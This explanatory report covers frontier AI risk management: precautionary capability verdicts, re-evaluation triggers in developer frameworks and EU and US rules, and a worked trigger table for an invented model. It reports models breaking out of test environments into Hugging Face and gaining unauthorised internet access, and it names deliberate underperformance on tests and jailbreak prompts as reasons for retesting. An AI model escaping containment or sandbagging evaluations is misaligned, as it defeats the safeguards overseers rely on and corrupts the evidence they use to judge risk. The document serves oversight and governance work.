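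A written argument can also become a polished defence of a decision already made. To guard against this, the writers can state at the start which decision the argument supports and which findings would defeat it. A separate team can then look for those findings. The argument is only as strong as the criteria behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. It reports that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established methods.

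### Objections to precautionary verdicts

#### They can hide weak measurement

A company with poor tests can never rule anything out, and it may present that failure as caution. The usual reply, that expensive safeguards give the company a reason to improve its tests, is weaker once those safeguards have been built. Anthropic had to build its ASL-3 protections the first time, but applying the existing filters to the next model costs far less than running another trial.

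A better defence is to publish what result would have cleared the model. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 with the limits of 2.8 times and 50%, which outsiders can use to question its decision on Sonnet 4. It withheld some other thresholds and results as sensitive, but shared the full assessment with its outside testing partners.

#### Frequent use makes them less informative

A model with a 6% chance of being above a threshold and one with a 60% chance can both receive the verdict "cannot rule out". If the verdict applies to every new model, it becomes as uninformative as a permanent alert. Developers could attach a probability range, or at least say whether the evidence has become more worrying since the last model. They may resist this because a number would be easier to criticise. thezvi considers the three leading companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none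 is willing to commit to anything.

A verdict that rules out a capability level can also be too vague. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 without having publicly defined that level, although it had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. The objection is partly right. Anthropic had described the capability it claimed to rule out, because in March 2025 it had added a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. But its system card called the work on ASL-4 threat models preliminary, so the verdict deserves less confidence than "ruled out" suggests, even if the model was as far below the level as Anthropic believed.

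#### Developers judge their own models

The main reply to this objection is to use outside evaluators, which companies now do more widely. The report on Argon has a section on independent testing for each type of misuse, and Google is taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

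This gives outsiders more influence over the evidence than over the verdict, because the company still decides what to do about any serious flaw a reviewer finds. Secrecy can also limit the public value of a review. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but shares only high-level results with the company, which doesn't publish them. The strongest arrangement would let reviewers choose some of the tests, see the full decision file and publish their disagreement without the company's approval.

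#### A capability is not a risk

Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A capability finding provides only part of the information needed to assess risk. Google DeepMind notes that anyone trying to use Deep Think's information would still need specialised skills and restricted tools and materials. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how uplift in a written test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

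Incomplete evidence about the rest of the risk is a good reason not to present a capability finding as a forecast of disaster. It is a weaker reason to delay safeguards, because a developer controls its model but not how many people will try to misuse it. The finding can justify proportionate precautions while researchers study the remaining risk. Anthropic's 2026 policy moves in this direction by requiring reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models.

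The same policy changed what a bad verdict can lead to. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Without a significant lead over competitors, the company would no longer commit to stopping. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

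The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may do little good if others continue, and that a strict rule, like Meta's old one, discourages a company from finding dangerous capabilities. But a freedom to pause places no duty on the company, which could pause anyway. Under the old pledge, outsiders could say that the company had to stop development if it reached a certain verdict and lacked adequate safeguards. Now they have to judge whether the company's explanation for continuing is good enough, so the published reasoning and the right to an outside review matter more.

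## What should cause a model to be tested again

A verdict applies to one version of a model, tested with the tools and techniques of the time. Developers often keep training a model after release, which can add skills the tested version didn't have. Better agent software can have the same effect without any change to the model's weights. Suppose the critical threshold for some attack is a 10% success rate, and testers measured 5%. If outsiders write software that raises the rate to 12%, the model has crossed the threshold.

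A model should be tested again when somebody publishes a prompt that gets past its refusals, because a decision that relied on those refusals no longer holds. Once models solve almost everything in a test, rerunning it can't show whether an earlier verdict still holds, though this doesn't make that verdict wrong.

Some conclusions about a model's safety become outdated sooner than others. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sort safety arguments by whether a model lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to cause harm. They consider arguments that a model lacks the means the most likely to weaken as models improve. Inability arguments are of this kind, so a developer that omits safeguards because its model is too weak to cause harm has a strong reason to plan the next test.

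### Types of trigger

A re-evaluation trigger is an event or measured change, fixed in advance, that requires a new assessment. METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies quotes triggers from nine developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a fictional developer, has a longer list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers updates that new laws require. Some of these triggers use "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in data and algorithms.

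| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Microsoft runs a first check at least every six months; Naver aims for every three | A jump just after a test |
| Growth in training compute | The template requires a light check at each doubling of effective compute | Gains from better tools or more computation per answer |
| New post-training (training after the main run) | The template requires a light check after each phase | Gains that users achieve by themselves |
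| Measured capability jump | OpenAI covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Skills outside the benchmarks |
| New tools or access | The template requires a light check before a model gets new tools or new teams get the model | Tools that outsiders build |
| Wider deployment | OpenAI covers changes such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model | Gradual growth in the number of users |
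| Incident | OpenAI may update its report on a model after a serious incident | Harm that nobody reports |
| Expert or outside findings | Google DeepMind reviews external evaluations where appropriate | Findings that never reach the developer |

A developer controls many of these events and can test the model before they happen. Incidents and outside discoveries can trigger a new test only if someone monitors for them after release.

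The Frontier Model Forum also treats an unexpectedly low score as a trigger for retesting. Such a score may come from a fault in the test or from deliberate underperformance by the model.

### Google's two-part test

Google DeepMind carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a later version of that model needs another one only if two conditions hold:

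1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
2. The company believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

A large improvement in translation would probably meet only the first condition. A large improvement in planning laboratory work would meet both if the company had accepted the model because it gave little help in the laboratory.

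Version 3.0, as METR quotes it, had only the first condition and gave the second as the reason for it. As written, the change can only reduce the number of full assessments. If six of ten updates in a year materially improved performance, the old rule would require six assessments. If the company believed that two of those six could undermine its earlier reasoning, the new rule would require two.

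This is defensible, because repeating weeks of biology tests after a gain in translation wastes scarce experts' time. The second condition is also easy to meet, since the company has to believe only that the increase *could* undermine its reasoning. But the company makes that judgement itself, and outsiders see only the assessments it decides to run. If it published a short note on each update that met the first condition but not the second, outsiders could check its judgement.

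One clear strength of Google DeepMind's test is that it compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the version just before it. Suppose each update improves a model by 10%, and an increase of 20% counts as material. The second update after a full assessment would count, because two increases of 10% compound to 21%, whereas no update would ever count if each were compared only with the previous version.

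Its main gap is that the first condition covers only changes in the model. A new way around the safeguards could invalidate the case for accepting a model that hasn't improved, and the two-part test wouldn't apply. The framework addresses this elsewhere by saying that the company "may" revise its risk assessments and safety cases in response to monitoring after release, but it doesn't require the company to do so or set a deadline.

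### Lighter checks and earlier versions

Developers can't run a full assessment on every version of a model, so they first look for signs that one is needed. When a post-training run ends, Google DeepMind considers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. If these suggest a material change, it may run lighter versions of its early warning tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar checks during training, when developers compare perplexity or benchmark scores with the pattern from earlier models. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

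A light check can detect improvement only if the test leaves room for higher scores. Google DeepMind's hard cyber challenges have left little room since Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of them. Checking whether a model is "still below" a threshold is also useless in a domain where the previous version had already reached it. In such a domain, the company accepted the risk because of its safeguards, so it needs to know whether those safeguards still hold against users of the stronger model.

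A related shortcut is to test an earlier version and assume that the final one is similar. Developers do this because a trial with human participants can take longer than the last stage of training. But late training can greatly change what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the newer one completed a simulated network attack twice as often. Each version had only ten attempts, so the result proves little, but it is still a warning. Delaney and colleagues argue that when a model is in internal use, many changes that each look insignificant can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed.

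To rely on an earlier version's results, testers have to show that the final version has gained less than the gap between the earlier score and the threshold. Finding "no significant difference" between the versions isn't enough. Suppose the earlier version scored 42% and the alert threshold is 50%, a gap of eight points. If each version attempts a different set of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so even identical scores would be compatible with a gain large enough to reach the threshold. With 400 tasks each, the margin falls to about seven points, which is just enough if the scores are identical. Giving both versions the same tasks would usually narrow it further. If a light check can't provide this much precision, the developer should repeat, on the final version, whichever tests came closest to a threshold.

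### From fixed multiples to judgement

Early policies relied more on numerical triggers. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second rule because it had no way to measure the effect of those improvements, according to the text METR quotes. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

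The number of assessments depends heavily on the multiple chosen. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold rule requires two assessments, a fourfold rule three, and a twofold rule six. The twofold rule is practical in METR's template because the template requires only a light check each time.

Judgement-based triggers have advantages over fixed rules. A compute rule can miss a small model trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, because such a model may become dangerous with little computation. OpenAI's list of triggers explicitly covers distilled models. Fixed rules can also require a full assessment when nothing relevant has changed, which uses up time that experts may need for a riskier model.

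However, because Google DeepMind gave up its fixed testing interval, outsiders can no longer put a number on the time between assessments when they calculate the safety margin. The 2024 framework matched the safety buffer to the testing schedule. It required early warning tests that a model could confidently be expected to pass before it came within a sixfold increase in compute or three months of fine-tuning of the critical level. The 2026 framework still ties its alert thresholds to the next full assessment, but the date of that assessment now depends on a later judgement.

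Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, but people may never agree on whether an increase was "material". Giving up fixed rules loses less than it seems to, because Google DeepMind described its interval only as an aim and outsiders couldn't measure effective compute. It is probably best to let judgement bring an assessment forward but never postpone it beyond a fixed date. Naver's policy roughly does this, with a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

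### What European rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models combines planned evaluations with reassessment prompted by new evidence. According to the provisions METR quotes, companies that sign it agree to run light evaluations at suitable points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model has. They also agree to monitor models after release, take serious incidents into account, and widen the assessment if the evaluations, monitoring or incidents give them reason to.

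A full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. Another is due if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. This resembles the second half of Google DeepMind's test without the first, so a new attack technique could be enough even if the model hadn't improved. The passage of time also requires a new assessment. For its most capable models, a company must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

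Under METR's template, the developer commits to monitoring a released model's capabilities, tendencies, effects, and available tools and access. The developer also promises to give independent evaluators the most capable versions of the model, including ones with minimal safeguards.

OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. For the first exception, METR's template also requires that the model's tendencies, tools and access haven't changed. A model with the same skills and a new connection to company email systems would qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the template's. OpenAI's separate rule on integrations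 that materially increase risk may still apply to that model.

The second exception depends on plans that can change. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If a company skips an update to a report because a successor model is three weeks away, and the successor is then delayed by four months, the update should be due immediately.

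OpenAI has also committed to recording, when it accepts a model's risks, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. This record is more useful than any of these dates because it lists triggers specific to that model and is written before anyone has a reason to explain them away.

### Internal use before release

Retesting a model only when it is released is too late for risks that arise from its use inside the company. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic did carry out a 24-hour review, including checks for deliberate underperformance, before its staff got Mythos Preview. A review of that length leaves time for automated tests but not for a human trial.

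California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text. Delaney and colleagues find the EU's position less clear, though they argue that several parts of the Code cover internal use.

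They propose that a company first ask whether its internal system poses a higher risk than any model it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If it does, the company should check whether anything has invalidated the previous safety case. If something has, the company should update the case within 14 days, either in full or only for the part that changed. If nothing has, a quarterly report is enough, and it also helps catch small changes that build up over time.

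Google DeepMind's framework requires a full capability assessment before a model's first external release, but not before internal use. For misuse, it requires safeguards on a model's use only when outsiders get access, which makes sense if the danger comes from amateurs who don't have internal access. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires approval before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the relevant capability levels. But a company can't know this without testing, so the light checks during development have to be good enough to detect when a model has reached a level.

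### Reassessment after the Hugging Face break-in

A reassessment after an incident has to cover the safeguards the developer relied on as well as the model's capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Repeating the models' cyber tests would have missed the main problem, which was that the isolated environments OpenAI relied on to contain its models during testing did not hold them.

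OpenAI's response therefore went beyond the models involved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused some work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and added network isolation and continuous security testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

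The same post gives the preliminary finding on Astra's cyber capability as a second reason for the changes. Astra had no part in the break-in, so the incident and the test result were separate triggers, within weeks of each other. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response to the test result, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate Astra before release. Because the responses to the two triggers overlapped, outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown came from the incident alone.

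Even after the first round of changes, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. EconoTimes reports that by November a model and its safeguards had to pass one safety review before employees could use the model outside research, and another before public release. OpenAI also examines alerts from internal use before it releases a model, and tests its barriers by having teams of models try to escape.

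These descriptions come from OpenAI, and the review at each stage is only as good as its tests. Still, the order is right, because a company that reviews a model before giving it to its own staff can find a dangerous capability while few people have access. Alerts from the staff's later work with the model then provide evidence that no benchmark can.

### A trigger table for an invented model

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron on March 1 after a full assessment. Heron has reached the alert threshold for cyber, is eight points below the one for biology, and is far below the one for AI research. The developer publishes these triggers with its verdict:

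| Event | Measured change | Assessment | Domains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Six months since the last full assessment | Full | All | September 1 |
| Larger training run | Effective compute doubles | Light | All | Before staff use the new version |
| New post-training | Any completed run | Light | All | Before staff use the new version |
| Capability jump | A score at least 4 points above the last fully assessed version | Full | The domain concerned | 14 days, and before release |
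| Unexpected drop | A score at least 4 points below that version | Light, with new elicitation | The domain concerned | 7 days |
| New tool | Heron can run code or use the internet | Light | Cyber, AI research | Before the tool goes live |
| Wider deployment | Customers can fine-tune Heron | Full | Biology, cyber | Before the change |
| Incident | Any escape from a test environment | Full, including containment | Cyber, AI research, and other models in the same environment | Pause at once; 14 days |
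| Outside finding | A credible report that Heron has passed an alert threshold | Light, then full if the result holds | The domain concerned | 7 days, then 14 |
| Saturated test | A score above 90% | Harder test, then a full assessment | The domain concerned | 30 days |

The deadlines depend on whether the developer controls the event. It can delay its own changes until it has tested them, but it can't delay an outside discovery. The 14-day limit follows Delaney and colleagues' proposal for safety cases. If expert red teaming takes longer, the developer treats the threshold as not ruled out until the work is finished.

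The trigger for a capability jump is four points, although Heron is eight points from the biology alert. With 400 different tasks per version and success rates near 50%, a version that had really gained eight points would reach an eight-point trigger only half the time, but a four-point trigger about 87% of the time. With the four-point trigger, a version with no real gain would set off a full assessment about 13% of the time.

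In May, new training raises Heron's cyber score by three points, and the developer releases the update after a light check. In June, another update adds two points. Heron is now five points above the March version, so it needs a full cyber assessment, although neither update alone would have required one. The full biology assessment can wait until September. In July, a university team reports that its agent software takes Heron past the biology alert threshold. Heron's biology score in the developer's tests hasn't changed since March, but the developer still has seven days to try the new software. If the result holds, the developer must complete the full biology assessment within another 14 days.
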